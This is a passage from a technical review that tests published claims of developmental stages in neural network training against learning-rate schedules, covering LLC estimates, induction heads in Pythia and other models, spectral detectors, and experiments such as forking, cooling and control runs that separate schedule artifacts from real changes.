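| a + b modulo 31, with weight decay | 94% on average over five seeds | 100%, reached sooner in all five |
| a² + b² modulo 97, without weight decay or layer normalization | fell from 61% to 23% at a spike near step 1,250 | rose smoothly to 85% |

In the first setting, spikes only delayed and weakened grokking. In the second, one spike destroyed much of an ability the network had already acquired, which is also a real change.

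Barron and colleagues argue that spikes seem to help when a network normalizes its signals before the output layer and has no weight decay. Each spike then enlarges the weights without changing the outputs, so later updates of the same size change the weights' direction less. The spike thus acts as a learning-rate cut that does not appear in the schedule. This would link the jumps in test accuracy to what networks learn from learning-rate decay, but it does not explain why smaller steps would help the network generalize.

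### Criteria for a schedule-triggered stage

A change triggered by a learning-rate event should count as developmental if it persists, alters what the network computes, and can also occur under a different learning-rate schedule.

A change that persists is not a transient like the dip in Ding's growth law after a short warmup. The formation of induction heads is a good example of a lasting change. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) measured how much lower the loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training and stayed there for the rest of the run.

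After a decay, it is harder to tell whether a change is lasting, because the loss stays low for as long as η does. Raising η again would bring the excess loss back, but it might also erase a pattern that the network can hold only at a low rate, so the loss's return would not prove that the network had learned nothing.

The change must also appear in a measurement of a specific computation, such as a head's attention pattern or accuracy on one kind of example. Lower overall loss is not enough, and neither is higher sharpness, even if it lasts and has consequences. Rofin and colleagues found that learning-rate decay in pretraining raised a model's sharpness, which made the model forget more during later fine-tuning. This could happen without the model computing anything differently when the decay began.

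Measurements of the network's computation should start well before the learning-rate event. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found that small transformers make hidden progress in their attention patterns while the loss is still flat. If the parts of a skill were already growing before the learning rate changed, the event may only have sped up their growth or made the skill visible.

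A change that also occurs under another schedule is not specific to one training recipe. Induction heads, for example, form both with warmup and at constant rates. The network in You and colleagues' experiments also learned the complex patterns in its data at a small constant rate. Li and colleagues obtained the same guarantee as for decay while keeping η small throughout, by adding noise to the network's internal signals and reducing that noise partway through training. Grokking is another example, since Barron and colleagues' networks generalized with weight decay and without spikes.

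This criterion matters less than the other two. If an ability appeared under only one schedule, its appearance would still be a real boundary in that run, but it would be wrong to call it a stage that networks of that kind go through.

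## Published stage boundaries checked against their schedules

Papers usually give the training steps of their stage boundaries in the main text, but often put the learning-rate schedule in an appendix or configuration file. Comparing the two can show whether a schedule event could have changed the detectors' readings, and whether the schedule determined how quickly a real change happened.

### A language model at a constant learning rate

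In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, a later version of their LLC study, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) fit a smooth curve to the LLC estimates with a Gaussian process, then look for points where its slope in log time is zero. Where the curve flattens between two rises without its slope reaching zero, they accept the flattest point if the slope there is below a fixed tolerance.

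The learning rate η affects the pace of training. A change of pace alone cannot create a peak or trough in the LLC curve, because stretching the time axis does not add either. It can create a flat stretch between two rises, because the estimate also stops rising when learning slows down. The tolerance for plateaus applies to the slope against log time, which is the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number. A rise of 0.001 per step therefore counts as 0.9 at step 900 and as 17 at step 17,000, so a gentle rise is less likely to be mistaken for a plateau late in the run.

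In the language model, the boundaries at steps 6,500 and 8,500 fall at a peak and a trough, while those at 900 and 17,000 fall at flat stretches. Hoogland and colleagues trained this model for 50,000 steps with a constant batch size of 100 and a constant learning rate of 0.001, without warmup or decay, so a schedule change cannot have caused any of the four boundaries.

The optimizer still has slow processes. With β₂ at 0.999, Adam averages squared gradients over about 1,000 steps, so the large gradients of the first few steps still shrink the updates somewhat at step 900. Weight decay was 0.05, which at this η would halve a weight in about 13,900 steps if no gradient opposed it. Both processes are gradual, so they could shift a flat stretch in the LLC curve but are unlikely to produce one on their own.

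The model's behaviour supports the boundaries. Around step 900, its predictions come closest to those of a bigram table, which lists how often each token follows each other token. Setting the positional embedding to zero, which removes information about token positions, barely changes the loss before step 900 but raises it afterwards. Heads that attend to the previous token strengthen between steps 6,500 and 17,000, and induction heads form after step 8,500. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the last stage, from step 17,000 on. They suspect that their small vocabulary of 5,000 tokens made the plateau at step 900 more prominent, because bigrams are more frequent with fewer distinct tokens.

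The third stage has the weakest support from the LLC estimate, which falls by only 1.57 between steps 6,500 and 8,500, after rising by 26.4 and 22.5 in the first two stages. At the sampler's nβ of about 22, a change of 0.07 in the excess loss would shift the estimate by about as much. But the same four stages appeared in all five seeds, and this agreement is stronger evidence here because the runs had no learning-rate schedule that could have produced the same boundaries in each.

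### A one-cycle schedule that peaks halfway

The regression transformer was trained for 500,000 steps on a linear one-cycle schedule, so η rose to 0.003 at step 250,000 and then fell. Schedulers of this type normally start at 1/25 of the peak, here 0.00012, and the table's rates are based on that assumed starting value. If η started at zero instead, it would be only 0.000012 at step 1,000, but the rates at the later boundaries would change by less than a fifth.

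| Boundary (step) | Learning rate η | Share of the run's accumulated learning rate | LLC curve at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00013, rising | 0.02% | flat between two rises |
| 40,000 | 0.00058, rising | 2% | peak |
| 126,000 | 0.0016, rising | 14% | flat between two falls |
| 320,000 | 0.0022, falling | 75% | trough |

None of the boundaries coincides with the schedule's peak at step 250,000. An LLC estimate that followed η closely would have reached a peak or a trough there, and the procedure would have marked it. The 100 checkpoints were evenly spaced, one every 5,000 steps, which is close enough together to show a turn there. The nearest boundary came 70,000 steps later, a gap much longer than Adam's memory or the time jitter takes to shrink in most directions.

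The direction of the later changes in the LLC estimate does fit the schedule. The estimate fell by 12.3 between steps 40,000 and 126,000 and by 44.1 between steps 126,000 and 320,000, and the learning rate η was rising for most of that time. The estimate then rose by 3.56 while η fell towards zero. A higher η adds excess loss, which lowers the estimate, and decaying η removes that excess loss.

The test loss limits how much of this the excess loss can explain. By the end of the run η was almost zero, so little jitter remained. The test loss fell by 0.079 between step 126,000 and the end, so the excess loss at step 126,000 was at most that much, unless the valley floor rose in that time. At an nβ of 67, an excess of that size lowers the estimate by at most 5.3, less than half of its 12.3 fall by then. By step 320,000 the bound on the excess loss had dropped to 0.029, so jitter can explain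 little of the fall of 44.1.

The smaller changes are less certain. If nβ was really 148, the value from the paper's formula, an excess of 0.079 could account for 11.7, nearly the whole fall before step 126,000. The end of the decay could explain much of the final rise of 3.56, which is also smaller than the standard deviation of 4.2 between repeated estimates.

η could also lower the estimate through curvature. Each direction contributes at most ½, so a fall of 44.1 requires at least 88 directions to lose their contribution. Hoogland and colleagues found a change that could do this. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, many of the weights in the last layer normalization, which rescales the network's signals before the output, went to zero, and the network came to base its prediction on a handful of dimensions. Over the same period it became worse at handling unusually large inputs. This is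 a real change in the computation. A rising learning rate might have driven the weights to zero, but the published runs cannot show whether it did, because all five seeds had the same schedule.

The schedule also explains only part of the Hessian curves. From about step 20,000, the trace and the sharpness fell while η rose from roughly 0.00035 to 0.0015, as expected if they followed the stability limit, which falls as η rises. Both turned upward at about step 120,000, although η doubled over the next 130,000 steps. A network held at its limit would have kept flattening until step 250,000. The raw sharpness need not follow the limit under Adam, so the upturn doesn't rule out a contribution from η to the earlier fall. But the upturn came close to the boundary at step 126,000, after which the collapse spread to earlier layers, and a change in the network is at least as good an explanation as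 the schedule.

Some evidence suggests that the first stage also occurs at a different learning rate. In a side experiment, Hoogland and colleagues trained networks on finite sets of regression tasks with a peak learning rate of 0.01, and these networks also began by learning a prediction that ignores the context. The comparison is imperfect because the networks accidentally lacked an output matrix after the attention layer.

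### Four signals in models from Anthropic

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training at the AI company Anthropic. Four signals changed together between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens:

- The in-context learning score, the gap in loss between early and late tokens, improved sharply.
- Induction heads formed.
- The training loss had a visible bump.
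- The output trajectory turned. For this, the team recorded each checkpoint's loss on 10,000 fixed tokens, each from a different text, and applied PCA to the results.

Three of these signals come from the model's loss on individual tokens, so they are almost bound to agree. A large change in how well the model predicts late tokens would move the in-context score, the overall loss and the PCA curve at once, whatever its cause. Only the attention pattern of the induction heads is not computed from the loss, so its match with the in-context score is the informative one.

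The team checked its schedule and reports that no planned change in learning rate, warmup or weight decay falls in the window, which spans billions of tokens. This rules out a direct response to a scheduled change within the window. An earlier warmup could still have affected how soon the heads formed, as Qu and Liu's results with small models suggest.

Comparing architectures gives stronger evidence than checking the schedule that the learning rate did not produce the bump in the loss. One-layer models cannot form induction heads in the usual way, and they did not go through the phase change. If the learning rate had produced the bump, it should also have appeared in one-layer models on the same schedule. Changing the architecture in ways that affected whether and when induction heads could form also shifted the improvement in in-context learning to match. Removing the heads from small trained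 models greatly reduced in-context learning, and because this result does not depend on timing, a coincidence with the schedule cannot explain it.

The team acknowledges that the evidence for large models is only correlational. But a confounder would have to produce both the attention pattern and the improvement, and only in models with more than one layer, which a scheduled learning-rate change is unlikely to do.

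### Pythia's warmup overlaps with its induction heads

Pythia is the most common choice for studying early training because few other model families have early enough checkpoints. Aoyama and colleagues point out that OLMo's first checkpoints come after 1,000 steps, by which time the model has trained on 4 billion tokens and the induction heads have probably formed.

*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) gives the Pythia schedule. Warmup takes 1,430 of the 143,000 steps, then a single cosine decay lowers η to a tenth of its peak, with no constant phase at the end. The configuration file of *1B deduped*, a one-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on text with duplicates removed, has the same 1% warmup. The peak rate ranges from 0.001 for the smallest models to 0.0002 for the 1.4-billion-parameter one, but the schedule changes at the same steps in all of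 them. With 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, warmup ends after 3 billion tokens, inside the window that Olsson and colleagues found in their own models.

The Pythia models have no checkpoint at the end of warmup. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced them, lists checkpoints at powers of two up to step 512, but none between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when warmup ends. The learning rate is 36% of its peak at step 512, 70% at step 1,000 and essentially 100% at step 2,000.

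The early checkpoints come from a second version of the models, which replaced the first in March 2023. In the first version, the learning rate for the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters fell to zero instead of a tenth of the peak. A stage boundary near the end of training in one of those older models therefore needs checking against the decay to zero.

Researchers commonly date Pythia's induction heads to about step 1,000. Aoyama and colleagues date the earlier point when the heads start to form, using the first bend in a fit of three straight segments to the induction score curve. Their formula, based on batch size and context length, puts this point at about 390 updates for Pythia, when the learning rate is 27% of its peak. That is not an independent forecast, because six of the 35 models used to fit the formula are Pythia models. When the team fitted the formula to six of its own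 training configurations instead, it gave about 330 updates for Pythia.

These forecasts are rough. For batches of 128 and a context of 1,024 tokens, the main formula predicts an onset at about 1,300 updates, but the measured onset was about 970. The measured onset changed little when the batch size rose from 128 to 512, which suggests that the formula may predict too early an onset for Pythia's very large batches. But even an onset at step 800 would be well inside the warmup.

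The formula itself could contain an effect of warmup, because the number of warmup steps varied with batch size and context length in Aoyama and colleagues' own runs:

| Batch size | Context length | Warmup ends (updates) | Induction heads start to form (updates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 9,770 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 2,440 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 610 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 305 | 2,900 |
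| 128 | 1,024 | 76 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 19 | 810 |

The heads formed later whenever the warmup was longer. Warmup length is 10 million divided by the product of batch size and context length, so a regression on those two variables cannot separate the effect of a longer warmup from that of smaller updates. The end of warmup did not determine when the heads began to form, but a weaker dependence would fit the data.

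Pythia separates the effect of warmup length from that of tokens per update, because its warmup lasted 3 billion tokens instead of 10 million. Its heads appear by about step 1,000. If warmup length determined the onset, Pythia's warmup of 1,430 updates should put it near step 5,000, judging by the runs with warmups of 610 and 2,440 updates. The number of tokens per update therefore explains the timing much better than warmup length does.

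Model size made no difference to the onset in Aoyama and colleagues' regression, which covers models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. This doesn't rule out an effect of the peak learning rate, which is lower for larger Pythia models, because larger models might learn faster at a given rate and the two effects could cancel. Checkpoints at steps 256, 512 and 1,000 are also too far apart to show small differences in onset.

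According to the model card of *pythia 70m*, every Pythia model trained on the same data in the same order, which further weakens agreement between sizes as evidence. Because the models share both the learning-rate schedule and the text at each step, either could cause boundaries to cluster at the same step in all sizes.

The formation of induction heads is still a real change, because the induction score measures where a head attends, and a higher η does not by itself make a head attend to the right token. The overlap with the warmup is a bigger problem for other detectors. If the loss, the sharpness and the estimated LLC all bend between steps 512 and 2,000, the induction heads and the warmup are both plausible explanations, and agreement among the three curves does not distinguish the two.

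The choice of score also affects how much the change appears to overlap the warmup. Aoyama and colleagues measured accuracy too, which is how often the model's top prediction is the token that repeats an earlier pattern. According to their fitted formulas for batches of 16 and a context of 1,024, the attention score starts rising at about 2,900 updates and accuracy at about 9,200. Accuracy doesn't change when the right token moves from last place to second in the model's predictions, so a detector that uses accuracy can register the change long after the heads have begun to form.

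### Changepoints on a handful of checkpoints

An algorithm that looks for a shift in level can badly misdate a response to warmup if it only has Pythia's early checkpoints. Suppose a statistic rises in exact proportion to η. At the 13 checkpoints from step 0 to step 2,000, it would stay below 5% of its final value through step 64, then reach 18% at step 256, 36% at step 512, 70% at step 1,000 and 100% at step 2,000. The best single cut falls between steps 512 and 1,000, so the algorithm would report that the new level starts at step 1,000. Researchers date the induction heads to the same step, although this statistic contains no information about them.

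Using the logarithm of the same statistic and leaving out step 0 would move the cut to between steps 32 and 64. So the same warmup could give a boundary at step 64 or step 1,000, depending on the scale of the plot, and neither is close to step 1,430.

The result in *The Ignition Index* is hard to interpret. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model had a boundary at step 256, when the learning rate η was at 18% of its peak, within the range where a smooth response to warmup could produce a boundary. But the 1.4-billion-parameter model had the same warmup and checkpoints and showed no boundary. A pure response to η should have produced one there too, unless the larger model's lower peak rate made the response too small to pass the detection penalty. A real stage boundary that occurs in only one of the two models would also fit. The boundaries alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

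The checkpoint spacing also distorts the calculation because the algorithm weights every checkpoint equally. More than half of the checkpoints come from the first 512 steps, when η was at most 36% of its peak, and only a few come from the cosine decay.

*How Large Language Models Get Stuck* applies changepoint detection to the gap in perplexity between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in a language model of the OPT family. The learning-rate schedule should affect this gap less than the loss itself, because excess loss common to both kinds of sentence cancels out. It cancels fully if the gap is measured as a ratio of perplexities, or equivalently as a difference between losses, but not if it is measured as a difference between perplexities. For example, if the perplexities are 60 and 50 and a learning-rate decay lowers both losses by 0.06, the perplexities fall to about 56.5 and 47.1.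 Their difference shrinks from 10 to 9.4, while their ratio stays at 1.2. A changepoint in the ratio is therefore better evidence of grammatical learning than one in the difference between perplexities.

Comparing losses on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences doesn't fully cancel the jitter if it affects the two differently. Wen and colleagues found that learning-rate decay lowered the loss more for text with more varied continuations, and grammatical and ungrammatical sentences may well differ in how varied their continuations are. A schedule can't reverse the gap between the two losses as easily as it can change the gap's size. If a model goes from preferring ungrammatical sentences to preferring grammatical ones, its predictions have changed in a way that matters, whatever determined the timing.

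Loss spikes can also make a series of checkpoints unreliable. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* leaves the one-billion-parameter Pythia model out of its comparisons between sizes. A loss spike late in that model's training led its developers to train it in a different number format, and one of its published checkpoints is defective. Induction heads form much earlier, so neither problem affects their onset, but either could explain a changepoint late in the run.

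### The runs compared

The verdicts in this table concern only whether the learning rate could have produced the boundaries or set their timing.

| Run | Schedule events | Claimed boundaries | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues, language model | none | steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 | not schedule artifacts; tests of behaviour support the stages up to step 17,000 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, regression transformer | η peaks at step 250,000 | steps 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000 | none at the peak; the collapse of weights is real, but η may have influenced it |
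| Olsson and colleagues, 34 transformers | none reported in the window | about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens | real change; one-layer models lack it |
| Aoyama and colleagues, own runs | warmup ends at 10 million tokens | onset at about 21 to 426 million tokens | real change, not tied to the end of warmup |
| Pythia, induction heads | warmup ends at step 1,430 | onset at about step 390, heads present by about step 1,000 | real change inside the warmup; other detectors could be responding to η |
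| Pythia, changepoints in *The Ignition Index* | warmup ends at step 1,430 | step 256 at 410 million parameters, none at 1.4 billion | undecided |

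## Experiments that separate an artifact from a stage boundary

Some published stage boundaries could still be artifacts because every run in the study followed the same learning-rate schedule. When a detector fires near a schedule event, its signal may be an artifact, a real change that the event triggered, or a coincidence. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by varying the schedule, by removing its effects from the measurements, or by measuring the network's computation directly.

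The tests differ greatly in cost. These figures are for the imaginary 10,000-step run with one random seed:

| Test | Extra training steps |
|---|---|
| Move the event to two other steps | 20,000 |
| Train at a constant rate | 10,000 for each rate |
| Fork before the event and keep the old rate | about 2,000 for each fork |
| Cool 21 checkpoints before measuring | about 4,800 |
| Average recent weights | none, but the averaging has to run during training |
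| Re-plot against accumulated learning rate | none |
| Replay a spike | about 1,000 for each branch |
| Circuit scores and ablations | none |
| Clamp or freeze parts of the network during training | 10,000 for each intervention |
| Control run with nothing to learn | 10,000 |

### Changing the schedule

Researchers move the end of warmup by retraining twice, once with a warmup half as long and once with a warmup twice as long. In the imaginary run, warmup would then end at step 250 or step 1,000 instead of step 500. Both an artifact and a real change triggered by the end of warmup move with it. A change that only coincided with the end of warmup should stay roughly where it was, so the test can rule out a coincidence but cannot separate the other two explanations.

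Changing the warmup length can also move a boundary that isn't tied to the end of warmup, because it changes the accumulated learning rate at every later step. After a linear warmup, the accumulated rate is the peak rate multiplied by the difference between the step number and half the warmup length. If a skill appears when the accumulated rate reaches 0.5, it would appear at step 750 in the original run, step 625 after the short warmup and step 1,000 after the long one. The skill moves only half as far as the end of warmup does. With the long warmup, it would appear exactly when warmup ends, so a researcher who tried only that length could wrongly conclude that the two are linked. The distance the boundary moves is therefore more informative than the fact that it moves.

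Training at a constant learning rate removes schedule events, so a boundary that still appears cannot be a schedule artifact. For a fair comparison, the learning rates summed over all steps should be the same in both runs. The one-cycle run's rates sum to 5.0, which equals a constant rate of 0.0005 over 10,000 steps.

A boundary that disappears at a constant learning rate is harder to interpret. Qu and Liu's induction heads formed after a 100-step warmup but not at any of three constant rates, so a real change may depend on warmup. A constant rate also does not remove every artifact. Adam's first updates are still too large, and the sharpness can climb to its limit and level off, which a slope detector could mark as a boundary.

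Forking a run takes less compute than retraining. Researchers load a checkpoint from just before the learning-rate change, continue training at the old rate and compare the result with the original run. If the apparent boundary is an artifact of the change, it is absent from the fork. If the change triggered a real stage transition, the transition happens later in the fork or not at all. If the two only coincided, the transition appears in both runs at about the same step.

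The fork needs the saved optimizer state and the same batch order. Restarting without Adam's running averages disturbs training, so one fork should continue with nothing changed, to check that it reproduces the original run. If the fork comes after the early schedule has already prepared the network for the change, both branches will show the change, and it will seem unrelated to the schedule. Forking from several earlier checkpoints reduces this risk.

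### Removing the jitter before measuring

Cooling removes excess loss from a checkpoint by training a copy of it for a short time at a small learning rate. Researchers measure the copy and then discard it, so the main run continues undisturbed. In the earlier example, where the curvature and noise variance are both 1, checkpoints saved at η = 0.1 and η = 0.05 have excess losses of 0.026 and 0.013. After 230 steps at η = 0.01, the excess losses are 0.0027 and 0.0026, so the gap that the schedule created has shrunk from 0.013 to about 0.0001. A bend that comes from excess loss should vanish from the cooled curves, but a change in the network should remain, even if the event triggered it.

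Brief cooling works only in steep directions. A direction with a curvature of 0.01 would need about 23,000 steps of cooling, during which the network could learn something new. If a skill requires a low learning rate, cooled copies from before the event may acquire it, which would make the boundary appear too early. Cooling also lets the sharpness rise, so cooled copies are unsuitable for studying curvature, and researchers should check that the LLC sampler still converges on them.

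Averaging the weights over the last N steps is nearly free. For SGD in a quadratic valley, the averaged weights have an excess loss of about

σ² / (2hN)

provided that N is much larger than 1/(ηh). The learning rate η has dropped out of the formula. With N = 200, the two checkpoints above have excess losses of about 0.0024 and 0.0023. The drawback is that averaged weights lag behind the run by about N/2 steps, and a sudden change is smeared over N steps. Near a real boundary, the average mixes two solutions and may perform worse than either.

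Re-plotting the curves against accumulated learning rate removes bends that appear only because the learning rate changed the speed of training. In the one-cycle run, the first 1,000 steps account for 4% of the accumulated rate, while the 1,000 steps around the peak account for 19%. Progress that is steady per unit of accumulated rate therefore looks like a burst of learning around the peak when plotted against steps.

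Bends in the loss or the sharpness can remain after re-plotting and still be artifacts, because both quantities depend on the current η. Re-plotting can also create bends. Adam's averages decay per step, so a drift that is steady per step will bend in the new plot wherever η changes abruptly. Re-plotting is most useful for comparing runs with different schedules. If a change occurs at different steps but at the same accumulated learning rate, the total movement of the weights probably determined its timing.

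### Replaying a loss spike

To find out what a spike changed, researchers restart from a checkpoint saved shortly before it and train several branches. One repeats the original run to check that the spike returns. Another moves the batches around the spike to later in training, which keeps the total data the same. A third keeps the batches in their original order but halves the learning rate until the risk of a spike has passed.

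Suppose a circuit score jumped near the spike in the original run. If the spike triggered the jump, the score will stay low in the branches without a spike, at least for a while. If the two coincided by chance, the score will jump in every branch. If the apparent stage boundary is an artifact, no such jump occurs, and the branches differ only in sharpness, jitter and Adam's averages until those differences fade.

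The PaLM team's replay, which Molybog and colleagues describe, was meant only to rescue a run. A stage study also needs to train the branch with the spike for long enough to compare the two networks. Skipping hundreds of batches, as the PaLM engineers did, could by itself delay a skill that the network would have learned from the skipped text.

Halving the rate can also mislead, because it creates two schedule events, one when η drops and one when it goes back up. If the exact repeat does not spike, perhaps because parallel hardware adds numbers in a different order, the lack of a spike in the other branches proves little.

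### Measuring the computation itself

The tests so far show what a detector responds to. To show that the network changed, researchers need a score for a specific computation. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used one in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* Their two-layer transformers saw two labelled handwritten characters and had to label a new one that matched one of them. Accuracy stalled at 50% because the network chose between the two visible labels at random, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Each attention head's score was its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong one, and the scores rose as the loss dropped.

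Ablation, which means switching off a component, checks whether the network uses what the score measures. When Singh and colleagues switched off any one of the eight heads in the second layer, the trained network's accuracy barely changed. Even losing the strongest head lowered it by only about one point. A researcher who removed one head at a time might conclude that no head mattered and dismiss a real change as an artifact. Singh and colleagues therefore also tested each head with all the others in its layer switched off, and the strongest head alone reached 98% accuracy.

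They also trained networks from the same initial weights with only one second-layer head active throughout training. Each network learned the task, but the abrupt drop in loss came later than in the full network, by an amount that depended on the head. Switching off heads would not shift a drop caused by the learning-rate schedule, so the delay is evidence that the drop comes from the circuit.

Singh and colleagues also used clamping, which holds chosen activations at set values throughout training. They identified three subcircuits that each develop smoothly and whose interaction may cause the abrupt drop. To test a claimed boundary, researchers could clamp the component that supposedly causes it and keep the learning-rate schedule unchanged. If the detectors still fire at the event, their signal does not depend on that component. However, clamping changes the gradients of all the other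 weights, so it may also affect unrelated changes in the network.

Breaking a skill into parts can make an artifact easier to recognize. Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025), in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, trained a transformer with about 2 million parameters on puzzles in which potions change the properties of stones. Each puzzle uses eight of 108 possible stones, in two halves of four. Accuracy is the product of the probability of choosing one of the eight stones, the probability of choosing the correct half given that, and the probability of choosing the right stone given both.

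The network learned to stay within the eight stones by about epoch 100, to find the right stone within the correct half by about epoch 240, and to choose the correct half by about epoch 320. This order implies accuracy plateaus near 12.5% after the first step and 50% after the second. A learning-rate event that only reduced jitter would be unlikely to raise accuracy within the correct half from 25% to 100% while the choice of half stayed near chance. Saha and colleagues also hid the stones' reward values from the network at every epoch, and accuracy fell below 10%, so the network relied on those values.

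In other runs they froze individual layers for part of training and found periods in which freezing delayed the later stages. Researchers could freeze the layer that seems to hold a new computation during the schedule event. A real change in that layer should then come later, while the detectors should still respond to η at the time of the event. But a frozen layer does not jitter, so freezing also removes part of the excess loss and can weaken an artifact enough to hide it.

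Removing data briefly is a gentler intervention. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small linear network that learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. They estimated how much each training example influenced the loss on other examples, and the influence peaked when the network began to learn a new distinction. When they retrained the network with an example removed for a short window, the removal did the most damage if the window coincided with the peak.

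The influence estimates come from the same kind of sampler as the LLC, so a peak at a schedule event could also be an artifact. The retraining check, which does not use the sampler, could test a claimed boundary by withholding, during the schedule event, the examples that teach the supposed skill. If the detector still finds a boundary at the same point in training, it is probably not responding to that skill.

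### A control run with nothing to learn

A control run applies the same schedule to a network that has already converged, for example by training the final checkpoint with the whole schedule again. Any boundary the detectors report in this run is an artifact, and its size shows how much of the claimed boundary the schedule could produce.

Repeated control runs also show how often the detectors mark a schedule event. The invented example with 100 windows used an assumed rate of 80%. A precise estimate takes many runs, because if the detectors mark the event in eight of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

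The schedule can look harmless on a converged network. If the network fits every training example almost perfectly, the gradient noise is close to zero, so little excess loss rises and falls with η. Raising η to its peak may instead destroy what the network has learned, and the detectors would then respond to real forgetting and relearning.

A new network trained on text with its tokens in random order can learn little beyond how common each token is, and its gradients stay noisy throughout training. Its curvature will differ from the real run's, though, so this control is better at showing that an artifact is possible than at predicting its size.

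### Spectral detectors of weight updates

Few detectors have undergone such tests. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) introduced a detector that uses only the weights. It subtracts each checkpoint's weights from the next checkpoint's, stacks ten consecutive differences as the rows of a matrix and computes the ten singular values, which measure how strongly the weights moved in ten perpendicular directions. The spectral edge is the place where the ratio between neighbouring singular values is largest, and it separates a few strong directions from the rest.

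In a language model trained on simple stories, with 51 million parameters by Xu's count, the ratio rose from about step 1,000 to step 5,000 and stayed high until about step 7,000. It then collapsed at step 7,500 ± 300 in all four seeds. Xu calls the pattern universal across seeds, but all four runs shared one setup, with a listed learning rate of 0.001, so their agreement cannot rule out a cause in the training recipe.

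The experiment on GPT-2 with 124 million parameters has a clearer confounder. Xu reports that the detector found a switch from one collection of web text to another at step 17,800, with an error of 200–400 steps. At the same step, the run changed from pretraining on a cosine schedule to fine-tuning at a constant learning rate of 0.00003, on different hardware. The detector found a real event, but the change in text, the change in learning rate or both could have triggered the detection.

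A learning-rate cut can create a spectral edge from pure noise. Suppose the ten rows are random and have equal length. In a space with 100 million dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular, so the ten singular values are nearly equal and every ratio between consecutive values is close to 1. If η drops tenfold partway through the window, the rows after the cut are ten times shorter. The singular values then form two groups, with a ratio of 10 between them.

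With a checkpoint every 200 steps, this false edge would last 1,800 steps, and the number of strong directions would appear to fall from nine to one. A learning-rate cut of about 11.5% would produce a ratio of 1.13, matching the peak of the ratio Xu tracked in GPT-2. But Xu's ratio dropped at the switch instead of rising, so this mechanism alone does not explain the detection. In the noise example, dividing each row by the learning rate accumulated between its two checkpoints would remove the effect.

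A change in the learning rate η can also alter the predicted limit on the number of strong directions, even if the Hessian stays the same. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026), a companion paper, the strength of a low-curvature direction is proportional to η. For a window of ten updates, the number of strong directions is at most the number of Hessian eigenvalues above 1/(10η). That threshold is 100 at η = 0.001 and about 3,300 at η = 0.00003. The derivation assumes a constant η.

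In the companion paper's controls, networks grokked in all 24 runs with weight decay and in only one of 24 without it. In two of the task families, a gap between singular values shrank sharply around the time of grokking in the runs with weight decay and gradually in the runs without it. These controls link the detector to a real change in ability, but weight decay also affects how the weights move.

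Xu also compared two optimizers on the 51-million-parameter model and found one strong direction with Muon and two with AdamW. The learning rates differed too, and Xu says experiments to separate the two effects are ongoing. Neither paper includes a run in which only the schedule changes. For GPT-2, researchers could fork the run at step 17,600 into four branches on the same hardware, one for each combination of old or new text and old or new learning rate. At 2,000 steps per branch, this would take about 8,000 steps.

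### A one-cycle run taken through the tests

Suppose researchers train a network for 10,000 steps on a one-cycle schedule. The learning rate rises from 0.0001 to a peak of 0.001 at step 4,500 and returns to 0.0001 at step 9,000. The loss falls by 0.008 per 1,000 steps before the peak and by 0.032 after it. The LLC estimate falls from 37.6 at step 2,500 to 36.0 at step 4,500, then climbs back to 37.6 at step 6,500. Because the trends in both the loss and the LLC estimate change at step 4,500, the researchers propose a stage boundary there.

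The schedule alone could produce these curves. If the excess loss is proportional to η and reaches 0.06 at the peak, it rises by 0.012 per 1,000 steps before the peak and falls at the same rate afterwards. Adding this to a steady decline of 0.020 per 1,000 steps gives the two measured slopes. With nβ = 67, the same excess in steep directions lowers an otherwise constant LLC estimate of 40 by 4.0 at the peak and by 2.4 at steps 2,500 and 6,500.

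The researchers retrain with the peak at step 3,000 and again with the peak at step 6,000. Both times the loss steepens and the LLC estimate turns at the new peak, and nothing happens at step 4,500. This is evidence that the original changes did not coincide with the peak by chance. A skill whose timing depended on the number of steps would still have formed at step 4,500, and one whose timing depended on the accumulated learning rate would have formed at about step 3,900 in the first new run and step 5,100 in the second. The learning rate could still have triggered a real change. For example, a circuit that forms only once η reaches 0.00095 would form at step 4,250 in the original run and at about steps 2,800 and 5,700 in the new ones.

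They then fork the original run at step 4,000, where η is 0.0009, and hold that rate until step 5,500. The fork's loss falls steadily by 0.020 per 1,000 steps, with no bend at step 4,500. At step 5,500 it is 0.006 above the original's, as expected from the difference in η. When the researchers switch the fork to the original schedule, this gap closes within a few hundred steps. If a high rate had triggered a useful circuit in the original run, the fork would lack that circuit and its loss would probably have stayed higher.

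Finally, they cool the 21 checkpoints from step 3,500 to step 5,500 at η = 0.0001. The cooled loss falls by 0.020 per 1,000 steps throughout, and the LLC estimate stays near 39.6, so the proposed boundary is an artifact.

If repeated LLC estimates had a standard deviation of 4.2, as in Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer, the researchers would need roughly a hundred estimates per checkpoint to see the dip of 1.6 clearly, and as many again to show that cooling had removed it.

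The table gives the conclusions that other results would have supported, assuming that the researchers also track a circuit score and that a triggered change occurs only if the learning rate η reaches 0.00095.

| Measurement | Artifact | Triggered change | Coincidence |
|---|---|---|---|
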